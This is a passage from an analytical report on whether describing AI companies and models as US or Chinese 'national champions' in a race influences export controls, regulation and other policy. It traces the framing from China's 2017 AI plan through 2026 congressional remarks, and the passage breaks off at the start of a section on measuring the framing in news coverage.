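# Does Treating AI as a National Champion Shape Policy on AI Rivalry?

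## What the national-champion image of AI is and how it could affect policy

The national-champion image of AI is a way of speaking in which an AI system, or the company that made it, represents a country in a contest between countries, nearly always the United States and China. Politicians, think tanks, executives and journalists use the image, often when arguing for or against a particular law. It is much easier to show that people talk this way than to establish whether it changes what governments do or only accompanies decisions they would have made anyway.

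The release of DeepSeek's R1 shows how much the description of an AI model can matter. DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025. The model roughly matched its American competitors and was free to download. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the remark, added that China might be about to overtake the United States, and reproduced a post that called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation to make American AI unprofitable.

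Described like this, R1 is a Chinese victory, and the obvious remedies are US policies toward China. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, questioned the Sputnik comparison because Chinese models still depended on American-made hardware and no single launch settles a continuing contest. It still urged the United States to build more AI infrastructure, encourage open-source work and overhaul its export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or know-how abroad. At the time, those limits let the American chip designer Nvidia ship only a weakened version of its best product to China.

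Other people saw R1 as something closer to a new public utility. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked it because it was free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025), an investor at Andreessen's own firm, likened such models to the coal and steam that drove textile mills and printing presses, and predicted that a cheaper supply would multiply the uses. Someone who sees R1 this way asks how to spread its use, who will keep the supply open and who will maintain it.

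The remedies are harder to tell apart than the descriptions, though. Rampell opens with Sputnik and ends with advice on how America can win the AI race, but that advice (open innovation and light regulation) fits both pictures. CSIS wanted more open-source work to help in the contest. So one cannot tell from a policy's content alone which picture its makers had in mind.

Amazon's release of Ergo in December 2026 was described in the same two ways. Amazon (2026) presented the model as a cheap tool that customers could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presented the launch as part of an intensifying US tech race with China. Both R1 and Ergo are open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model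 responds. Amazon's announcement is mostly about cost and control, but it also ranks Ergo first among *American* open-weight models on the coding tests it reports.

### From favoured firm to state's agent

"National champion" is an old term in industrial policy for a company that a government picks to compete abroad on the country's behalf and supports with subsidies, protection or rules made to suit it. The OECD's *Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) gives several examples. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and sold it to private owners in 1994; aircraft became the country's top export. Britain used research subsidies in the late 1960s to merge several computer makers into ICL. France merged the state-owned gas company GDF with Suez, which fended off an Italian bidder.

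The OECD volume's background note examines the case for creating champions by merger, using a method worth borrowing. It breaks the case into four assumptions: that bigger firms are more efficient, that markets alone fail to produce firms big enough, that firms have too little incentive to merge, and that governments can tell which firms to back. It then reviews the theory and evidence for each and finds the support weak.

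Some AI companies are moving towards being national champions in this older sense. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, describes reported talks between the Trump administration and OpenAI about a government stake, and a reported investment in DeepSeek by China's state-backed AI fund. She warns that a government that owns part of a laboratory may hesitate to act against it on safety or antitrust grounds. She thinks the Chinese state wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips so that demand grows along the whole domestic supply chain, and that it is naive to see the investment as simple support for a champion. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* calls DeepSeek China's national champion for large language models, and says that the designation slowed its research.

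Present-day talk often goes beyond the national-champion image and treats AI as a proxy agent, an actor that serves another's purposes. Rivals feared that a steel or aircraft champion would take their sales. In telecommunications, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compete Against the New Breed of National Champions* records a different worry, that a company's growth could give the Chinese government undue access to American communication networks. With AI, the suspicion extends from the company to the product, because whoever shaped a model might influence the people who ask it questions and let it do work. Rampell dismisses the story of a Communist plot behind DeepSeek but still worries that an adversary could slant a model's answers. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points to Chinese regulations that require models to uphold "core socialist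 values".

Being a national champion is different from being a government's proxy. A government can subsidise a firm whose models do nothing for the state beyond earning money, and a firm that has never received a subsidy can still be legally required to obey the government.

### Four claims inside the image

Communication scholars would call the image a frame, a way of presenting a subject that selects the problem, the actors and the remedies that seem natural. The usual source is Entman (1993), who held in *Framing* that framing is selection plus salience, and that frames typically define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. The national-champion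 image has nearly the same structure, with a Chinese model in place of the rebels.

Entman considered what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or impose sanctions first and go to war later, but rarely discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A fierce debate over whether chip controls or subsidies will win the AI race can be just as narrow, because neither side has to ask whether there is a race to win.

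Some scholars find definitions like Entman's too loose to use. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) reports that complaint along with a set of criteria that answers it: a frame needs identifiable features of language, must occur commonly in journalism, must be easy to tell from other frames, and must be recognisable to people other than the researcher who proposed it. The national-champion frame has a better chance of passing if it comes apart into claims that someone could check:

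1. States are the contestants.
2. AI companies and their models serve their home state.
3. One side's gain is the other side's loss.
4. There is a lead, or a finishing line, that matters.

People rarely make all four claims together. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opens by describing two countries "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. This description makes states the contestants and the stakes large, but it does not imply that DeepSeek or OpenAI takes orders from its government.

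R1 does not fit easily with the idea that gains and losses cancel out. Chatham House's *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (2025) puts the fall in Nvidia's market value on 27 January 2025 at $589 billion. Yet American start-ups could build on R1 for free, which is why Rampell called it a gift. Saying whether "America" gained or lost overall requires a further argument about how to combine the losses of Nvidia's shareholders with the gains of software developers.

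Drexel calls a decisive lead the default ambition in Washington, but he doubts that either side will get one, because Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. His case rests partly on scepticism about AI that rapidly improves itself. If that scepticism is wrong, a short lead could matter a great deal. It also matters what the lead is in. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) suggests that a Chinese model that trails on benchmarks may still reshape geopolitics.

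The main reason to distinguish these claims is that different policies depend on different ones. A ban on foreign models in government offices makes most sense if models serve their home state. Cutting safety rules to save a few months makes sense only if a lead matters. Agreements between rivals are nearly impossible if every gain for one is a loss for the other, but they remain possible if states are merely the contestants. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while each regarded the other as its chief enemy.

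### Neighbouring ideas

The race frame is broader than the national-champion frame because it presents AI development as a contest between any competitors, whether states or companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, is between companies, most of them American. An executive who says "we cannot afford to fall behind" may be thinking of a domestic competitor, so anyone who counts every such statement as a reference to rivalry with China will overestimate how common the national-champion image is.

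"Arms race" is a narrower and more loaded term than "AI race". Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, distinguish "arms race" and "AI cold war" from "AI race" and "AI competition" because the military terms bring in securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the "arms race" label for AI as a whole because they see AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, but they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses.

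"Sovereign AI" refers to a state's desire for AI that it controls. Chatham House expected R1 to help other countries build cheap systems of this kind, and a government can want one simply to avoid depending on foreigners, without trying to beat anyone. In the two largest powers, this desire overlaps with their rivalry. Zhang says that China's AI fund pursues self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency in chips is also a response to American export controls.

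The word "competition" is also ambiguous, because economists use "competition policy" to mean antitrust, the law against monopolies and harmful mergers. In this report, competition means rivalry between states, and policy on AI rivalry covers the export controls, subsidies, domestic rules and international agreements that governments adopt with that rivalry in mind. Antitrust is part of the subject when a government hesitates to break up or restrain a firm because it wants that firm to face foreign rivals.

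### How image and policy could be related

Wording can move opinion. Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The sure option was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. Effects on political questions can be smaller. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* cites a 2011 study in which people who read of crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour public-health measures than people who read of it as a "beast", but most people in both groups still favoured law-and-order measures. A minister with advisers, donors and an intelligence briefing may be harder to sway than the participants in these experiments, or may already have made up her mind. Entman also cautioned that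 finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

There are at least four ways in which the national-champion frame and a given policy could go together.

**The frame causes the policy.** Officials come to see AI as a national contest and choose measures they would not otherwise have chosen. Heeks and He cite the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, both fictional, on which American officials based policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger for Beijing, which may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Evidence for this explanation would show that the image influenced deliberations before the decision, and that officials who had the same facts but did not share the image wanted a different policy.

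**People use the national-champion image to justify a policy they chose for other reasons.** Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him and argues that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric to hold off regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that casting developers as strategic assets justifies aggressive investment and helps them shape the rules that govern them. If this is right, we should find that the same people wanted the same policy earlier but argued for it on different grounds.

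Real rivalry could produce both the national-champion image and the policy. China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and the Pentagon wants AI for battlefield superiority. A government that noticed this might restrict chip sales even if nobody described AI as a national champion. In that case, policy should follow changes in capability and military use, even when such talk is rare and among officials who avoid it.

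**The policy produces the national-champion image.** The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that American controls give Beijing grounds to conclude that American laboratories belong to a national-security project. Both governments then feel pressure to pull their laboratories closer. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. If this explanation is right, talk of national champions should increase after a policy measure, especially among the people it hit.

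The evidence seldom supports just one of these relations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes a news column about Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, which says that the administration's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation and calculated every move to stop China getting there first. This is some evidence that the frame was more than a justification, since they were blunter in private than in public. But they were still talking to journalists, and we would expect them to worry sincerely about China whether the frame or the rivalry itself was driving policy. The relations can also reinforce each other. Heeks and He report an argument that American talk of AI as a security threat has encouraged similar talk from the Chinese state, and vice versa.

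Several kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether the national-champion image is a cause of policy, an excuse for it or a by-product. Tracing the image through think tanks, speeches and company papers shows who took it up and what they wanted at the time. Counting how often it appears in the news and in legislatures shows when it spread. But Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) note in *Contending Frames* that narratives about AI both reflect and shape public perceptions, so a count cannot settle which came first. The next step is to compare the image with how AI companies and models behave, and then to run survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. It makes sense to study actual decisions only after that. Chip export controls come first, using process tracing, which looks for the evidence that each rival explanation of a decision predicts.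 Domestic regulation and antitrust follow, then agreements between Washington and Beijing. The picture of AI as shared infrastructure needs the same tests, since it too may be any of the three.

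## Tracing the image through think tanks, speeches and company papers

Tracing the image means finding the earliest texts that contain it, following its phrases into later ones, and recording who was speaking each time and what they were asking for. What they were asking for matters most. The image looks like an excuse if an executive brings up China only when a committee is considering regulating his company, but it looks more like something officials already believed if they talked that way before any lobbyist reached them.

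The best evidence that one text borrowed from another is an explicit credit. An unusual phrase that appears in both texts is decent evidence too, and so is a person who worked on both. The word "race" is almost no evidence, since people use it whenever two parties want the same thing. Checking the original texts also helps, because quotations tend to get shorter as people repeat them.

### 2017 to 2021: Beijing's plan and the American reaction

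American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from the AI news outlet Transformer. That July, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for developing AI up to 2030. The State Council wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition", in the English of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It wanted a "first-mover advantage" and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

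In this plan, states are the contestants and a lead matters. The plan also includes champions in the old industrial sense, which it calls "backbone enterprises". China's science ministry later picked a "national team" of companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. Fortune (2021), writing about the choice of Tencent, described the Chinese government as "picking national champions", as it had in the past.

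But international competition is only one theme of the plan's opening survey, which also covers economic growth, an ageing population and the risks of AI. The plan's basic principles include letting companies choose their own technical direction and sharing open-source work, which fits poorly with reading the plan as a declaration that other countries' gains are China's losses. Many Americans later took the plan as the start of the race, but the State Council justified its urgency by pointing out that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy.

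The most famous line comes from Vladimir Putin, who said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that he said this in a "science lesson" on 1 September 2017, at the start of the school year. According to The Moscow Times, Putin went on to say that it was important to prevent monopolies in the field, and that Russia would share its technology if it became the leader. He was claiming that a lead matters enormously while denying that Russia's gain had to be anyone's loss, and he didn't ask for any particular policy.

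Others then used the line for different purposes. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with the sentence about ruling the world but omits the promise to share. Elon Musk treated the line as a warning and wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". A researcher who traced only the phrase would group Putin and Musk together.

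By then Americans were drawing their own comparisons. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic in 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS described the technological contest as at least as consequential as the space race. But there were still alternatives to the national version of the story. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, predicts many AI arms races among many countries and probably no face-off between the United States and China. Its reasoning is that AI is general-purpose software, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship.

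Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two Cambridge researchers, gave an early warning about the language of an AI race. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, is dated 15 November 2017, about four months after the Chinese plan. They wrote that people were increasingly using the rhetoric of a race, sometimes about military matters. They thought it partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced goals and the competition between companies for a small pool of researchers. But they worried that both the rhetoric and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to look for other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

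Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in April 2018 is the best early example of an executive using the image under pressure. Senators were questioning him because Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law might prevent a repeat. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* records him replying, in part, that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas like face recognition, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". News photographs also showed his prepared notes. The section on breaking up Facebook calls US tech companies a "key asset for America" and adds that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies".

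This answer, too, has been retold only in part. Transformer presents it as an argument against restricting American innovation. Zuckerberg did make that argument, but in the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent before using sensitive features such as face recognition.

In *Senator Sullivan* (2018), a transcript published by the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, Sullivan invites Zuckerberg to agree that nobody could have built Facebook in China. Zuckerberg replies that there are "some very strong Chinese internet companies", and Sullivan tells him that he was supposed to say yes. Asked next whether Facebook is too powerful, Zuckerberg calls the Chinese companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", replacing Sullivan's flattering story about American freedom with a warning about China. When Sullivan then asks directly about regulating or breaking up big companies,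 Zuckerberg talks about finding the right regulation and doesn't use the line in his notes.

Zuckerberg spoke more openly when technology executives testified to Congress again in July 2020. Fortune (2020) reports that he contrasted American values with the internet that China was building and exporting, and said there was no guarantee that American values would win. No other executive put it so starkly. Google's Sundar Pichai said that his company's success helped to maintain America's technological edge.

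The first major American government text in this history is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote that "we must win the AI competition" that was intensifying the rivalry with China, and called it a competition of values too. They said they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, recognisably a reply to Beijing's goals for 2030. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, and a White House council on technological competitiveness. They defended the expense by comparing it with Eisenhower's interstate highways, so a text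 about winning also presents AI as infrastructure.

The commissioners didn't treat every Chinese gain as an American loss. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* describes deep and often mutually beneficial ties between the two countries' academics and markets, and recommends a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing. It calls for "targeted disentanglement" rather than a complete break. The commissioners also said that the impressive work of China's AI firms would not concern them from a security point of view if the country were not ruled by an authoritarian party that threatened American interests.

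### 2022 to 2024: a finishing line appears

The prize was vague in the early texts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a more definite version became popular in Washington policy circles. Transformer breaks it into three ideas: artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, a lead of a few months could be worth almost anything.

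Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy construction to beat China. He comes close to saying that only one side can win.

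In "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to important chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies in exchange for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. The competitors here are alliances, and the plan depends on the allies' lead. In the clearest case of borrowing in this history, Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a think tank with long-standing ties to the American military.

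Meanwhile, Andreessen was using the image to ask the government to leave American developers alone. In an essay against AI safety regulation, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had used the Chinese threat to ask for construction, and Amodei had used it to ask for chip restrictions.

### 2025: the image reaches the White House's front page

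On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. The next day, Alexandr Wang, who ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", above a code that linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

Wang's advertisement was probably not a reaction to R1, since he had made the same arguments for years and newspapers don't usually sell, design and print a full page overnight. The revocation of Biden's order wasn't a reaction to R1 either. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order, but he was defending a decision Trump had already made. Andreessen's comparison of R1 with Sputnik came days later and included no policy proposal, which left CSIS and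 others free to add their own.

OpenAI produced the most complete version of the image in its comments to the administration on a planned AI strategy. The company hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would continue to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". This wording presents Chinese companies' products as the Communist Party's and OpenAI's own models as representatives of democracy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the comments, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data.

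The administration published the strategy, its AI Action Plan, in July. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the plan was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation. In its first line, the administration says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Dominance is a stronger word than leadership, which two countries can share.

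The goal of the race had changed, however. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, models and software, so the winner would be whoever had the most users. McBride similarly argued in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* for faster adoption at home and partnerships to spread American AI abroad. People who share Sacks's view may therefore prefer to sell chips to China, while those who share Aschenbrenner's want to withhold them.

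### 2026: Congress, the White House and Beijing's answer

American politicians were using blunter language by the summer of 2026. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. He added that the leading nation would set the terms of the world's economy and hold the military high ground (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not afford to let any adversary gain a technological edge.

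Two weeks later Banks called it "a moral race" at a Hudson Institute event on export controls, where Representative Brian Mast said that "America is the superhero" and China the supervillain. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes a more measured remark by Mast, that AI gives a country superpowers and what the country becomes depends on what it then does. Two days before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" in AI.

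In September, when asked about slowing or regulating AI, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing the edge would be a national security threat. Both men also said they wanted "guardrails", so using the image did not commit them to rejecting all safety rules.

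Chen (2026) reports these last remarks and collects Chinese responses to them in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and that everyone should develop AI jointly and openly for the good of all. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University, objected to a "winner-takes-all" approach and said that governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages or hold back other countries.

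The Chinese speakers deny that one side must lose, but they still largely treat states as contestants. Xin described China as a strong competitor, and the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that the United States would not constrain China's progress. China also has good reason to want everybody to agree that restricting competitors is dangerous, because it is behind and the United States is restricting its supply of chips.

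In 2017 the State Council wrote openly about seizing the initiative in international competition, but it was instructing Chinese officials, while Guo was speaking to foreign journalists. Governments often talk about rivalry more freely at home, so the contrast doesn't by itself show that Beijing has changed its mind. Recent domestic texts are a better comparison. Transformer cites an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, in which China's economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. It adds that the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. These texts show little sign of the finishing line that Aschenbrenner describes, though they don't establish whether China's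 behaviour matches its language.

American phrases reach China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it comes from someone who had read the line and expected it to affect a policy debate.

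### Which claims the texts share

Sorting the texts by the four claims the image implies takes some judgement. Wang's word "war", for example, suggests that one side must lose, but he may have meant only that the matter is urgent.

| Text | States are the contestants | Firms or models serve their state | One side's gain is the other's loss | A lead matters | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
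| Chinese AI plan, 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | State support for research and industry |
| Putin, 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes | None, beyond preventing monopolies |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Yes | In his notes | In his notes | Yes | Room to innovate, no break-up |
| US commission, 2021 | Yes | Chinese firms, partly | No | Yes | Research and chip funding, a White House council, talks with China |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | No | Nearly | Yes | A trillion-dollar building programme |
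| Amodei, 2024 | Yes, in alliances | No | Partly | Yes | Limits on rivals' access to chips |
| Wang, 2025 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | A five-point plan to win |
| Andreessen on R1, 2025 | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes | None in the remark |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fewer rules, faster building, exports |
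| Banks and Mast, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Keeping America's lead, in a debate on export controls |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | Joint development and global governance |

Almost all of these sources describe AI rivalry as a race between states and say that a lead matters. Far fewer claim that companies or models serve their state, which is what separates the national-champion frame from ordinary talk of a race. That claim is clearest in the company papers (Zuckerberg's notes and OpenAI's comments), where each company is seeking the role of champion for itself.

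The policies also vary far more than the claims do. People started from roughly the same premises but asked for research money, talks with Beijing, chip restrictions, chip exports and looser copyright. We can therefore infer rather little about a speaker's preferred policies from their use of the image.

### Did industry spread the story for gain?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell think it did. Their May 2026 paper, the basis for much of the Transformer article, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to advance a broad agenda that included military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned about race rhetoric in 2017.

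Much of the evidence concerns people and companies that talked about the race and benefited from it. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfare would win, and his company, Scale AI, got a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either "we own AI" or America's adversaries do, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". An advocacy group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge.

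The speakers and their audience also overlap. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology appointees, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm. Wang already had connections to the new administration when he addressed the president in a newspaper.

Profit is weak evidence of motive, though, because people also act on sincere beliefs. Aschenbrenner argued that the world was about to spend enormous sums on chips and power, and then invested in both. This can be seen as profiting from the story, but we would also expect him to do it if he believed his own argument.

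Better evidence comes from private remarks and preparatory papers. Zuckerberg's notes are good evidence because they list the Chinese threat under the measure he wanted to prevent. The New Yorker also reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is a single official's judgement, but it comes from someone Altman made the claim to.

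The article concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also grants that Washington's strategy reflects genuine strategic concerns, though he thinks it rests on an incomplete understanding of the competition.

Belief is easier to separate from interest when the two conflict, but in the argument over selling chips to China, the positions of Nvidia and Anthropic both fit their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, a definition of winning that suits its sales. At a summit covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Amodei said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Anthropic has no chip sales to lose, and restrictions on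 Chinese laboratories handicap its competitors.

Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, said at the same event that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", though she wanted to sell other chips abroad. Her position goes against AMD's interest, but only slightly, because the law already blocked those sales. Amodei's call in September 2026 for slowing AI development is a better example of a company leader going against the company's interest, because a slowdown would delay Anthropic's own products. But Chen, citing Reuters, reports that he wanted democratic countries to slow only as far as they could without giving up American companies' lead.

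None of these cases is clear-cut, but they do count against the idea that the story is merely a sales technique, because companies trying to sell more would not normally propose to sell less. Industry's interest explains particular texts well, above all Zuckerberg's notes, the campaign against the Californian bill and OpenAI's comments, but it is a poor explanation of where the story came from. The Chinese plan came before Zuckerberg's testimony, and the commission's worry about an authoritarian rival would have made sense to American officials without help from Facebook. Samm Sacks told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If she is right, companies were using a fear that officials in Washington already had.

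The critics also have connections, which they disclose. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. It has funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, as well as CSET and RAND, which the article names among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. To its credit, the article criticises some of its own funder's beneficiaries, but a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks would probably like the conclusion that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety.

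### When similar words have separate origins

Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI will rule the world. Banks, an Indiana Republican, said in 2026 that the leader will set the terms of the world's economy and command the military high ground. People have said similar things about sea power, oil and nuclear weapons, and anyone who thinks AI is powerful and sees states as rivals will say something like this on their own, so the resemblance doesn't show that Banks got the idea from Putin.

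Shared events produce the same illusion. Many people talked about China and AI in late January 2025. They had all just seen R1, and some, like Wang, had prepared their remarks before it appeared, yet a chart of their statements would look like a message spreading from person to person. The Sputnik comparison is similarly hard to trace. Booz Allen and CSIS had invoked the space race in 2017, but an American looking for an example of a rival's technological surprise could think of Sputnik without having read a sponsored article.

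Critics add to the confusion by using the vocabulary they are criticising, so a search for "AI race" finds them too. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China scholar Kyle Chan tried to correct the belief that everyone was sprinting towards AGI by saying that Chinese policymakers and companies were focused on "running several different AI races", such as one for more efficient models. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes of two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

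Tracing people's careers rather than shared phrases avoids some of these problems. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the chip controls of October 2022 to a few officials whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSCAI. Such careers are a plausible route from a report to a decision, even without shared wording. But senior figures in the Biden administration may have already seen AI as a contest with China and hired people who agreed.

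## Counting the image in the news and in legislatures

Researchers have to count uses of the image to learn how often ordinary readers and legislators came across it, because a collection of famous quotations can't show that. They first choose a corpus, the body of texts they will search, and write rules for what qualifies as a use. They then read a sample by hand to see what the rules miss or wrongly include. Finally, they divide the number of articles that use the image by the number that mention AI at all, because otherwise the count would mostly measure how much people were writing about AI.

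The share of articles counted as using the race frame can vary greatly with the search rule. In a word search for CSET, Imbrie and colleagues found the frame in roughly 3 per cent of The New York Times' AI articles from 2012 to 2020. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found it in 69 per cent of the newspaper's AI articles from 2017 to 2019. The years differ, but the gap is mainly due to the search rules. Imbrie and colleagues required a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term like "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". Schiff accepted any article with at least one word from a list that includes "compete", "ahead", "war" and "China", and a long newspaper article will often contain one of those whatever it is about.

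Schiff's list works much better on tweets. He hand-checked 1,000 tweets about AI by members of Congress and found that 98 per cent of the tweets the list marked were correct, and that it marked 79 per cent of the tweets it should have. He did not hand-check the newspaper articles.

### Borderline cases and trained classifiers

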